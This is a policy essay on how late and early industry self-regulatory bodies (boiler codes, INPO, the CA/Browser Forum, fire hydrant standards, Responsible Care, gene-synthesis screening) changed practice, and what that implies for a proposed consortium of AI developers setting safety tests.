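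Capability thresholds can still favour the founders if the standard also specifies which safeguards developers must use. For example, if it requires developers to monitor every user, a company that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot comply once other people run the model on their own computers. The rule would exclude open models even if another safeguard worked as well, much as ASME's letter cast doubt on any fuel cutoff with a delay. A fairer rule would set the level of protection and let developers show how they achieve it.

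Publishing the test methods would let competitors check whether a threshold reflects the danger or merely suits the founders' products. The body could publish the procedure, the scoring rules and the founders' own results. An independent evaluator could keep the questions, which would have to stay private because models might learn the answers in training and some questions about weapons would themselves be hazardous. Developers should be able to choose among several evaluators, since critics already suspect that Amodei's preferred evaluators are too close to Anthropic.

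Free tests for small companies would deal most directly with the problem that Salop and Scheffman described. If the companies with $40 billion and $200 million in revenue each needed $20 million of testing, and the body charged both the same share of revenue, the rate would be about 0.1%. The large company would pay $39.8 million and the small one about $200,000. Waiving the small company's fee would add only about $200,000 to the large company's bill.

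Founders that want a common practice should be willing to pay for it. In the example at the start of this section, the founders gain a total of 9 when the last two developers join, and the newcomers lose 2. The founders could cover that loss, for instance by paying for the newcomers' testing, and keep most of the gain. But free testing does not help a company that has to wait months for a result while its competitors' models are on sale. The body would also need to test all models, including the founders', in the order they arrive and by a fixed deadline.

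## Late bodies that changed established practice: boilers, nuclear plants and web certificates

Three shared bodies changed established practice in their industries, although each began after firms had settled into their own habits. American engineers published a code for steam boilers in 1915, after decades of explosions. Nuclear operators set up an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Browser makers and certificate sellers have met since 2005 to agree on rules for secure websites. In each case, a state, a regulator or a browser maker could shut out firms that refused to comply, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the body itself caused.

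### Boilers

No American state had a legal boiler code for most of the nineteenth century, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, so a boiler's safety depended largely on its maker and owner. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe, but most explosions hurt people in one place, and few drew national attention. By 1890 Americans were using more than 100,000 boilers, and more than 2,000 had exploded during the previous decade, which is about 200 a year, or at least one boiler in 500.

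The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, made an early attempt to change this by selling inspection and insurance together. An owner who wanted cover had to let its inspectors in and fix what they found. The inspectors also saw boilers from many makers, so the company could learn which designs tended to fail. But insurance was optional, so the owner of a worn-out boiler could save the premium and keep running the boiler. The explosions of the 1880s came after the company had been operating for more than a decade.

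The engineers' society, ASME, also had the knowledge. By 1885 it was considering uniform methods of testing boilers, according to its *The True Harnessing of Steam*, but it had no way to make anyone use them.

A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 changed that. The factory was running an old boiler as a backup while it serviced a newer one. The old boiler shot through three floors and the roof, and burning coals fell on workers trapped in the wreckage. In ASME's account, the society assembled a five-person Board of Boiler Rules the next year, and the state legislature endorsed the short document the board drafted. The board is better known as a state body, so ASME may be claiming too much credit. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets. Makers now had to follow them to sell boilers in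 Massachusetts.

Once other states began to write their own rules, boiler makers that sold across state lines had to satisfy several sets. Makers who had seen no need for a common code now had a commercial reason to want one. ASME set up a committee to write one in 1911 and produced the first edition in 1914. According to ASME, that edition was a single book of 114 small pages, while the modern code fills 28 books.

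Some manufacturers and railway managers still opposed regulation, and ASME could not overrule them, but states could by writing its code into law. In December 1919 Ohio's chief inspector, Carl Myers, met inspectors from other places to plan a national board, because makers still faced different codes in different places. By 1982, when the Supreme Court decided the Hydrolevel case, 46 states had adopted parts of the ASME code.

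Explosions became rare over the twentieth century, even though engineers were running boilers at higher pressures. It is less certain how much the code contributed, because factories were also replacing their steam engines with electric motors, steel was improving, and insurers had been inspecting boilers for half a century. A count of explosions can also overstate the improvement if the number of boilers fell. If yearly explosions fell from 200 to 50 while the number of boilers halved, each boiler would have become half as likely to explode, rather than a quarter as likely.

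The order of events is more informative than the totals. ASME had the expertise for some thirty years before it wrote the code, and during that time boiler makers built as they liked. They changed once states could keep their boilers off the market. The code itself probably made the states' rules better and more alike than they would otherwise have been. Because ASME was a society of engineers, not a consortium of boiler makers, this case is weak evidence about whether rivals would have written a strict code for themselves.

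### Nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is closer to what AI developers have in mind, because the companies it inspects founded it and pay for it. Before 1979 each American utility ran its reactors its own way, and many treated the regulator's rules as all that safety required. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* states that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed "fundamental problems involving hardware, procedures, training, and attitudes". INPO opened that December, when dozens of reactors were already running.

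INPO works mainly by visiting plants. A team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities watches the work and compares it with standards that members helped to write and have promised to meet. In January 2026 INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. About one person in six therefore came from a company that INPO inspects. The people on loan know where problems at a plant are likely to be hidden, and they take what they learn back to their own companies.

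INPO briefs the company's chief executive on its findings, with the responsible managers present, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It also rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how its president went through the ratings in front of the utilities' chief executives at a closed session of the annual conference. An executive with a bad rating had to sit among peers whose own plants might suffer because of it.

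That fear explains why the companies gave INPO so much power over them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says they are committed because they recognize that one utility's actions affect all the others. The industry oversees INPO but gave it authority to press any individual member to change.

The operators' mutual insurer refuses to cover non-members of INPO, and Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get any insurance. If he is right, operators effectively have to join, even though membership is formally voluntary.

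At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure was not enough on its own. INPO had criticised the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years, but the company had not changed much. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then targeted the company's management. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive and its president soon left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

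Peer pressure arguably failed here, since the worst performer ignored its peers until the regulator stepped in. The NRC had not fixed Peach Bottom earlier either, and its order dealt first with the operators. INPO blamed the people who ran the company, whom other utilities' executives were well placed to judge. But INPO's assessment had its effect while the plant was earning nothing and needed the NRC's permission to restart. If the plant had been running normally, the company could probably have ignored the assessment as it had ignored the earlier ones.

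The usual evidence of INPO's success is the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns, when a reactor's protective systems stop it without an operator's order. In the industry's own figures, the average American reactor had about seven of these per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and fewer than two by the early 1990s. (A reactor that runs 80% of the time operates for about 7,000 hours a year.)

That is a large change, but INPO was not the only influence on the plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new equipment, better training and more staff. New reactors tend to shut down more often while their operators learn to run them, so the average would have fallen as the many reactors that opened in the 1980s aged. Owners also lose a good deal of revenue when a reactor shuts down, which gives them a reason to avoid shutdowns even without INPO.

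Unplanned shutdowns are an imperfect measure of safety. INPO tracked them and set goals for reducing them, so this number was the most likely to improve. An operator can reduce shutdowns through better maintenance, which makes the plant safer, or by making the protective systems slower to react, which may not. A plant can also run smoothly for years while the chance of a rare, severe accident hardly changes.

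INPO and the NRC have also become hard to study separately. They jointly prepared the latest US report, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This closeness is useful to both, but a plant manager who receives a poor INPO report will wonder how the regulator would judge it.

### The first rules for web certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's address to an encryption key. Organisations called certification authorities issue certificates, and many charge a fee. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. If an authority is removed from the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning, and the customers switch to another authority.

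The CA/Browser Forum, which brings together certificate issuers and browser makers, first met in 2005, when commercial issuers had been selling certificates for about ten years. The issuers had developed different procedures and had no common standard for checking a buyer's identity. The forum writes requirements but does not enforce them, according to DigiCert (2021), a large issuer.

In 2011 a series of attacks exposed weak security at some issuers. Intruders broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and forged certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. That November the forum, then made up of 40 issuers and seven software suppliers, adopted its first general rulebook, which took effect in July 2012. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011) stated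 that the rules were not mandatory "unless and until" software suppliers adopted and enforced them. Of the five browser makers The Register (2011) asked about enforcement that December, only Opera committed to making compliance a condition of trust.

The following year was therefore a rare chance to see what effect a late standard has with little enforcement. *Web PKI* (Delignat-Lavaud, Abadi and colleagues, 2014) examined about 1.5 million certificates that trusted issuers had produced in the year before and the year after the rules took effect.

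| Feature of certificates | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Do not identify the issuer's policy | 27.8% | 1.75% |
| Lack the required field for site names | 28.09% | 6.48% |
| Offer an online check for cancellation | 79% | 98.7% |
| Meet every requirement tested | 0.39% | 0.73% |

The first three rows show a real change in a single year. The last row makes the problem look worse than it is, because one missing detail is enough to fail a certificate. But issuers improved most where the change was easy, such as adding a policy identifier, which mostly means editing a template once. Close to 5% of certificates covered names on private office networks before the rules took effect, and that share barely changed afterward. These certificates prove nothing, because thousands of networks can use the same name, but customers wanted them. The forum was phasing them out slowly, and they could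 stay valid until October 2016.

There was also some enforcement. Microsoft and Mozilla already required issuers to pass a yearly audit, and the main audit standards added the new rules in late 2012 and early 2013. Some issuers may have complied because they expected auditors to check.

The improvement was much larger over a longer period. For *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar, Wang and colleagues wrote software to check certificates against the forum's rules and an older technical standard. They found errors in 12.4% of certificates from 2012, 2.9% from 2014 and 0.02% from 2017.

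Much of this improvement came from a change in who issued certificates. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues them free and automatically, had signed 61% of all valid certificates by July 2017, and only 13 certificates out of its 37 million contained an error. But the number of faulty certificates fell as well as the percentage, from about 287,000 in 2012 to about 24,000 in 2016, so the addition of good new certificates can't be the whole explanation.

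By then browser makers were also withdrawing trust from issuers. Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting WoSign and StartCom because they had backdated certificates, and in 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec, one of the largest sellers. Kumar and colleagues found that, among large issuers, those with more errors were more likely to have lost a browser's trust. Small issuers with bad records attracted little discussion, and many did not improve. Nearly half of the issuing organisations still made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. This pattern is consistent with the threat of removal causing much of the change in practice, although large issuers can also afford better software.

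### The fight over certificate lifetimes

A certificate records what was true on the day of issue. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the site's address has changed hands or that someone has stolen the key. Yet long-lived certificates suited almost everyone who bought or sold them, because each renewal takes work. In the 2000s a customer could buy one that lasted six or eight years, according to Sectigo, another large issuer.

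Issuers may also reuse an old identity check when they renew. If they can reuse a check for *D* days and a certificate lasts *V* days, a browser may end up relying on information that is

*D* + *V*

days old. In 2019 both limits were 825 days, so the information could be 1,650 days old, or about four and a half years.

The forum had been shortening certificates gradually. Its first rulebook limited them to 60 months, and then to 39 months from April 2015. Helme recounts that an attempt to cut the limit to about one year failed in February 2017, and the next month members agreed on 825 days with no issuer voting against it.

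In 2019 Google proposed limiting the lifetime of web certificates to 398 days, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require two-thirds of the certificate issuers' votes and a majority on the browser side, so the issuers could block any proposal. In the forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), all seven members on the browser side voted yes. Among the issuers, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained, so the ballot failed.

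Entrust, one of the issuers that voted no, argued that the ballot addressed hypothetical problems and that nobody had produced a full security analysis. Bailey (2019), writing for Entrust in *Ballot SC22*, also cited a DigiCert survey in which 81% of the customers who replied opposed the change and 70% replaced their certificates without any automation. The change was a real burden for customers, who had no vote in the forum. DigiCert itself missed the voting deadline and apologised in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC22* (2019), saying it would have voted yes.

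Apple then acted alone, announcing in February 2020 that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned its customers that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which all the issuer's other certificates depend. In May, an issuer's representative was still asking Apple to put this in writing (Santoni, 2020, *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). Businesses did not want their websites to fail on iPhones, so Apple's decision ended the old maximum regardless of what other browsers did.

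The forum wrote the limit into its rules that July. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) passed with 15 issuers in favour and four against. Seven of the 15 had voted no the year before. The ballot bundled many changes together, so an issuer could vote yes without supporting shorter certificates. The Greek issuer HARICA voted yes, though in *VOTING BEGINS* (2020) it called the ballot "overloaded" and the 398-day limit controversial. By then, voting no could not have kept the longer certificates in use.

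The most ambitious cut came in April 2025. Apple proposed lowering the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and the period for reusing checks on site names from 398 days to 10. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers and all four browser makers that voted were in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted no. Six of the issuers that voted yes had voted no in 2019.

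| Date | Proposed or imposed limit | Issuers for and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 825 days | No votes against | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11 to 20 | Failed |
| February 2020 | 398 days | No vote | Apple imposed it from September |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other changes | 15 to 4 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 to 0 | Passed |

The final step cuts the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days. A company with 1,000 certificates that uses each one for as long as allowed would make about 7,800 renewals a year, up from about 920 under the 398-day limit. Hardly anyone could do that many by hand. In return, the maximum age of the information a browser might rely on falls from 796 days to 57.

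The sellers probably agreed partly because they were afraid of Apple. In 2023 Google had said it intended to introduce a 90-day limit through either a ballot or its own policy, and Sectigo read that passage out on its podcast. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. It cited Entrust's record of compliance failures, not its votes, but other issuers had just seen Google shut out a well-known competitor.

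However, shorter certificate lifetimes had also become easier to adopt. Let's Encrypt had been issuing 90-day certificates since 2015, which proved that automatic renewal could work for millions of sites, and DigiCert and others were building similar tools to sell. The 2025 ballot also phased in its limits in several steps over four years, whereas the 2019 ballot had allowed about seven months before its first limit took effect. An issuer could therefore have sincerely supported the 2025 ballot after opposing the one in 2019.

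Even an issuer that wanted everyone to switch to shorter certificates had little incentive to go first, which suggests another reason for having a common rule. SSL.com voted for shorter certificates in 2019, 2020 and 2025. It began issuing certificates under the first step of the new schedule on 11 March 2026, four days before the deadline, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Its new certificates last 198 days, just under the 200 that the rules allow. A seller that moved much earlier would have given its customers more work than its rivals did.

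### Who could shut a firm out

In the example of five developers, a penalty above 7 would make each developer switch even if no other did. A certificate issuer that loses the trust of a major browser faces a similar penalty, since it loses most of its market. A utility whose plant must stay closed faces one too.

| | Boilers | Nuclear plants | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could shut a firm out | States that adopted the code | The NRC | Browser makers |
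| What the body could do by itself | Publish a code | Inspect, rate and shame members | Set common rules by vote |
| Change before anyone used that power | Little, until Massachusetts made rules | Probably substantial, but not at Peach Bottom | Cheap fixes in 2012–13; costly ones mostly waited |

The last row needs careful reading because a power can affect firms long before anyone uses it. The NRC could already close a plant when INPO began, and every chief executive at the conference knew that. Certificate issuers had seen what happened to DigiNotar a few months before they adopted their rulebook. None of the three cases shows what a late body can do when no such power exists.

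The bodies seem to have mattered most where the practice was complicated and an outsider could not easily see whether a firm was following it. Apple could limit a certificate's life on its own because the limit is a single number that a browser can check instantly. Apple would have found it much harder to write the whole 2011 rulebook, covering identity checks, records and audits, without the issuers' knowledge of their own business. INPO could likewise judge a plant's management in ways that a regulator's rules did not cover.

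The browser makers were also unusual members of the forum because they wanted higher standards for certificates but did not sell them, so stricter rules burdened them less than they burdened the issuers. AI has no close equivalent. Cloud platforms could refuse to host a model that had failed a common test, but the largest ones belong to Google, which develops its own models, and to Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

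### Separating the body's effect from the gatekeeper's

For boilers, a historian could use the fact that states adopted the code at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explosions per 10,000 boilers fell from 20 to 8 in states that adopted it and from 20 to 14 over the same years in states that had not. The estimated effect of making the code law is the first change minus the second:

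(8 − 20) − (14 − 20) = −6

The law would then account for 6 of the 12 explosions avoided, and better steel, insurers' inspections and other factors for the remaining 6. But once a few large states required the code, a maker might build all its boilers to it. Boilers in the other states would then become safer too, and subtracting that improvement would wrongly attribute it to better steel.

INPO's effect is harder to isolate, because badly rated plants tend to improve anyway after an unusually bad year. A fairer test would compare plants that narrowly received a poor rating with plants that narrowly avoided one, excluding any that the NRC was also pursuing, to see which group improved more before the next visit. A researcher would need INPO's confidential ratings to do this.

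Certificates offer the best test because they are public, and anyone can check whether they follow most of the rules. One could compare rules that browsers enforce automatically with rules that only the forum has adopted. One rule in the second group, in place since 2011, requires issuers to cancel a certificate within 24 hours in some circumstances, so their customers need to be able to replace one within a day. The members who proposed the 2025 ballot admitted that practice had not necessarily kept up with this. Shortening certificate lifetimes to 47 days will push customers to automate their renewals, which may enable them to replace certificates that quickly.

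## Bodies whose standards did not take full hold: fire hoses, chemicals and gene synthesis

Boiler makers, nuclear operators and certificate issuers all faced someone who could stop them from doing business. No one with that power backed the fire-protection groups that agreed on a standard hose coupling in 1905, the chemical companies that began Responsible Care in 1989, or the gene-synthesis companies that adopted a common screening protocol in 2009. The first two efforts came late, while the third began when its industry was young. All three changed some practices, mostly where the change cost little or paid for itself.

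### The Baltimore fire and the 1905 coupling

In the nineteenth century, American makers of fire hydrants patented their designs, including the threads that join a hose to a hydrant. Unusual threads protected a maker from competition. By 1904, an employee of the National Bureau of Standards had found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country, according to *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004).

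On 7 February 1904 a fire started in the basement of a Baltimore business. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses did not fit the hydrants. More crews came from as far away as New York and Altoona, and only some of their hoses fitted. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Nobody knows how many of those buildings would have survived if the hose and hydrant threads had matched.

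The Boston fire of 1872 had already shown the danger, according to a circular on the coupling from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The National Fire Protection Association and the fire insurers' national board had both called for a standard before the Baltimore fire, with little support. In 1905 a committee of the association specified two fittings: a 2.5-inch outlet for hoses, with 7.5 threads per inch, and a 4.5-inch outlet for pumpers, the engines that boost the water's pressure, with 4 threads per inch. Fire chiefs, insurers and waterworks engineers endorsed the standard, but none of them could make a city adopt it.

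By 1914 only 287 of the country's 8,000 cities and towns, less than 4%, had couplings and hydrants that conformed to the standard. Although 897 cities had agreed to adopt it by 1917, only 390 were using it. By 1924 that number had reached 700. Some cities changed only after a major fire of their own.

Eighty years later, Seck and Evans tried to count how many of the 48 largest cities had standard hydrants. No central record existed, so they worked mostly from a manufacturer's files and asked each city's fire chief to check the result.

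| Outlets that meet the 1905 standard | Cities out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Both hose and pumper | 18 |
| Hose only | 22 |
| Pumper only | 3 |
| Neither | 5 |

A century after the fire, only 18 of 48 cities comply fully with the standard. That figure is the usual summary, but it slightly understates how far the standard spread. Forty of the 48 have the standard hose outlet, and fire districts just outside the big cities generally have fully standard hydrants. Only two of the ten most populous cities comply fully, compared with 16 of the other 38. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if cities with more hydrants found them harder to replace.

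### Why the old hydrants stayed

A city's own hoses fit its own hydrants, so a national standard helps it only when a fire is so large that crews arrive from elsewhere. To adopt the standard, the city has to pay up front to change thousands of hydrants and its hoses to match. It could instead fit standard outlets as old hydrants wear out, as Baltimore did after 1904, but then its crews have to work with two kinds of outlet for years.

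Adapters further weakened the case for switching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has 5,000 hydrants and converting each one costs $200, or $1 million in all. Mismatched threads add an average of $100,000 a year to its fire losses. Over 20 years that comes to $2 million, ignoring interest, so converting is worthwhile. Now suppose its neighbours can equip their 50 engines with adapters for $400 per engine, or $20,000 in all, and that this prevents nine-tenths of the extra losses. That leaves $200,000 in losses over 20 years, which is too little to justify spending $1 million on conversion.

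Adapters work well for neighbouring fire departments that know each other's hydrants. Maryland districts near Washington carry them because the capital's pumper outlets differ from theirs. Adapters are less reliable in the kind of disaster that prompted the standard, when help comes from further away and crews may not have the right one. In October 1991 a fire in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people and destroyed more than 2,400 houses. Visiting engines with standard 2.5-inch couplings could not connect to the city's 3-inch outlets, which was one of many problems that day. Oakland then replaced all its hydrants.

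Developers could build something similar for AI, such as a table that translates OpenAI's risk levels into Google DeepMind's. The table would be useful and take little work to make, and it would remove much of the pressure to agree on one set of levels. It would be least reliable for new kinds of models that its compilers had not considered.

### Responsible Care without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care to repair its members' shared reputation. Nash studied environmental codes of this kind and found that trade associations imposed them only in industries the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. These codes therefore tend to arrive late, after companies have given people reasons to distrust them.

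Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. They covered what a company should do but not what results it should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but let each company decide how much to reduce them. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

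*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

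Adding up pounds of chemicals would be misleading, because some are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore calculated each plant's total as

*E* = Σ *w*ₓ*e*ₓ

where *e*ₓ is the number of pounds of chemical *x* that the plant released and *w*ₓ is a weight for its toxicity. The weight is 1 divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Ten pounds of the most toxic kind therefore add 10 to a plant's total, while 40,000 pounds of the alcohol add only 8.

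A plant's releases also depend on its size and what it makes. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of each size and type would normally release in a given year, then measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in the simpler comparisons, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between companies.

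Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the programme had caused none of it. Lenox credited the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Non-members also began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning critics' attention to non-members. If so, the program also shielded its members from criticism.

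### Adverse selection

King and Lenox also found that members released more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and tended to work in dirtier lines of business. One explanation is adverse selection, in which a voluntary scheme attracts the companies that most need to look better. This can happen whenever outsiders can see which companies belong but not how they behave.

In an invented example, suspicion from customers, neighbours and inspectors costs a careless company $10 million a year and a careful one $3 million. Membership costs $2 million, has no requirements that anyone checks, and halves the cost of suspicion.

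| | Careless company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from membership | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of membership | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | Gains $3 million | Loses $0.5 million |

The careless company joins and the careful one stays out. Now suppose that inspectors check every member, so that membership removes all suspicion. The careful company saves $3 million, pays $2 million and joins. The careless company saves $10 million and pays the same $2 million, but it also has to fix its plants. If the repairs cost less than $8 million a year, it joins and becomes safer. If they cost more, it stays out, and the public has reason to suspect that its plants are unsafe.

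The evidence for adverse selection in Responsible Care is weaker than the theory. The trade association dated from 1872 and made the programme a condition of membership, so most of the companies taking part in 1990 had joined a lobbying group rather than a safety scheme, and dirtier companies may have had more reason to lobby. Adverse selection also predicts that additional dirty companies will join once the programme exists, but King and Lenox found that companies joining or leaving after 1990 differed little from existing members. Their results fit moral hazard better, since members could keep the badge whether or not they made an effort.

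For AI, selection might also work the other way. The companies planning a shared body in 2026 are among those with the most detailed published frameworks. A developer with poor practices would gain more from joining later, once the badge had value, so the body would need its checks in place before admitting others.

### More pollution, perhaps fewer accidents

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the two groups differ in ways the data do not show. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that King and Lenox did not fully solve this problem. King and Lenox's method of allowing for lasting differences relied on the few companies that joined or left. It also used factories' own, often unreliable, reports of yearly changes in output.

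To estimate how Responsible Care affects a plant's pollution, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at the company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical, for example, it has more reason to join. Joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing else has changed there. If membership reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner.

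They found the opposite. Their final estimate, from 2013, used data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset three to four years of that decline.

The method assumes that New Jersey's troubles affect Louisiana only through membership in Responsible Care. A company that moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana would break that assumption and make the programme look worse than it was. The exact figure is therefore somewhat uncertain. But two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

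The same two economists got a different result for accidents. In a companion study of the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of about 0.7 accidents. Even the smaller figure is evidence that a body with no real penalties reduced accidents.

A plausible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and lowers its share price, so advice on preventing accidents is worth following even if nobody checks. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, so a company saves money by ignoring advice about it. Members of a consortium of AI developers could similarly be more willing to adopt shared methods for protecting their models from theft than costly tests for harms to strangers.

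### Certification from 2005

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by informed outsiders. The chemical industry partly adopted this approach. In the 1990s it had added a voluntary peer review, and more than 60% of members took part, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a management system that outside auditors would certify, and certification became compulsory from 2005.

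King later described this as a success for research. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

Later evidence does not support that. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants once certification became compulsory. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant change in how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

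These results do not rule out a modest effect from certification, which could be lost in the ordinary fluctuations at hundreds of plants. More than half of the members had already been through peer review, so they may have learned little from certification. Another likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that auditors certify a management system by checking that a company has procedures and follows them, so a plant can pass without reducing its emissions.

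An AI body would make the same mistake if its third-party evaluators checked only that each developer had followed its own safety framework.

### The rival screening codes of 2009

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence a customer sends. Nearly all of this work is for medicine and basic research, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus or a toxin gene. Companies therefore screen orders, comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens, and check who is buying.

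The gene synthesis industry was less than a decade old when its members began to organise. Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded in 2001, added sequence screening after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed. By the middle of the decade, many suppliers screened orders, each in its own way, and a few refused to. Seven companies formed a first consortium in 2006. It worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2010) covers most of this history.

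A group of five German companies, the International Association Synthetic Biology, started work on a code of conduct in 2008. A human expert would assess each order that screening software flagged, and the company would fill a genuine match only after verifying the customer. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method. Software would compare orders with a predefined list that the companies updated often, and no expert would review the matches.

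Other companies and specialists objected that this was weaker than what most suppliers already did, and by September the two companies had dropped it. The German group finished its code that November. Two weeks later, DNA2.0, GENEART and three other large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with their own protocol. Like the German code, it required experts to review flagged orders, a step DNA2.0 and GENEART had earlier proposed to skip.

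Tucker's explanation is that cheating was unprofitable. Screening cost little compared with making the DNA, and the market for illicit orders was too small to support a company. Large customers could also insist on screening, as the drug company AstraZeneca did with its suppliers. A supplier that ignored accepted practice might be liable if someone misused its product. As in the five-developer example, the relevant comparison is what a company gained by staying out while the others adopted the practice, which here was almost nothing.

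It also helped that the companies had little to change. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that the German group's code mostly described what had become common practice. GENEART and Blue Heron both said that their screening hardly differed from it. The 2009 bodies were therefore less early than their dates suggest, because they formed after most leading companies had started screening, though practices were still similar and easy to adjust.

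The companies disagreed more about control. GENEART and Blue Heron declined to sign the German group's code because it left technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. The German group had drafted its code openly and let any company take part, whereas the IGSC's founders wrote theirs in secret. The two codes were nearly the same, but only IGSC members would have a say in later changes to the IGSC's code, which worried smaller suppliers. Starting early evidently doesn't stop large companies from writing the rules among themselves.

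### What the early start secured

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the five founders' share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80%, and Tucker puts their share of the market at more than 80%. By comparison, the fire hose standard had reached less than 4% of cities after nine years.

Those market figures date from 2009, and the first comes from the founders. They also overstate the consortium's reach, because the five founders were a tenth of the 50 or so companies making genes at the time. The other 45 or so shared the remaining fifth of the market. An 80% share would normally be enough to establish a compatibility standard, but a company outside the consortium could sell its DNA just as easily, and a single supplier that does not screen weakens the protection the others provide.

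The incentive to stay out may also have grown. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), Gammack, who heads a supplier that screens, calls the IGSC's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". He says screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale. This is close to the opposite of Tucker's view in 2010.

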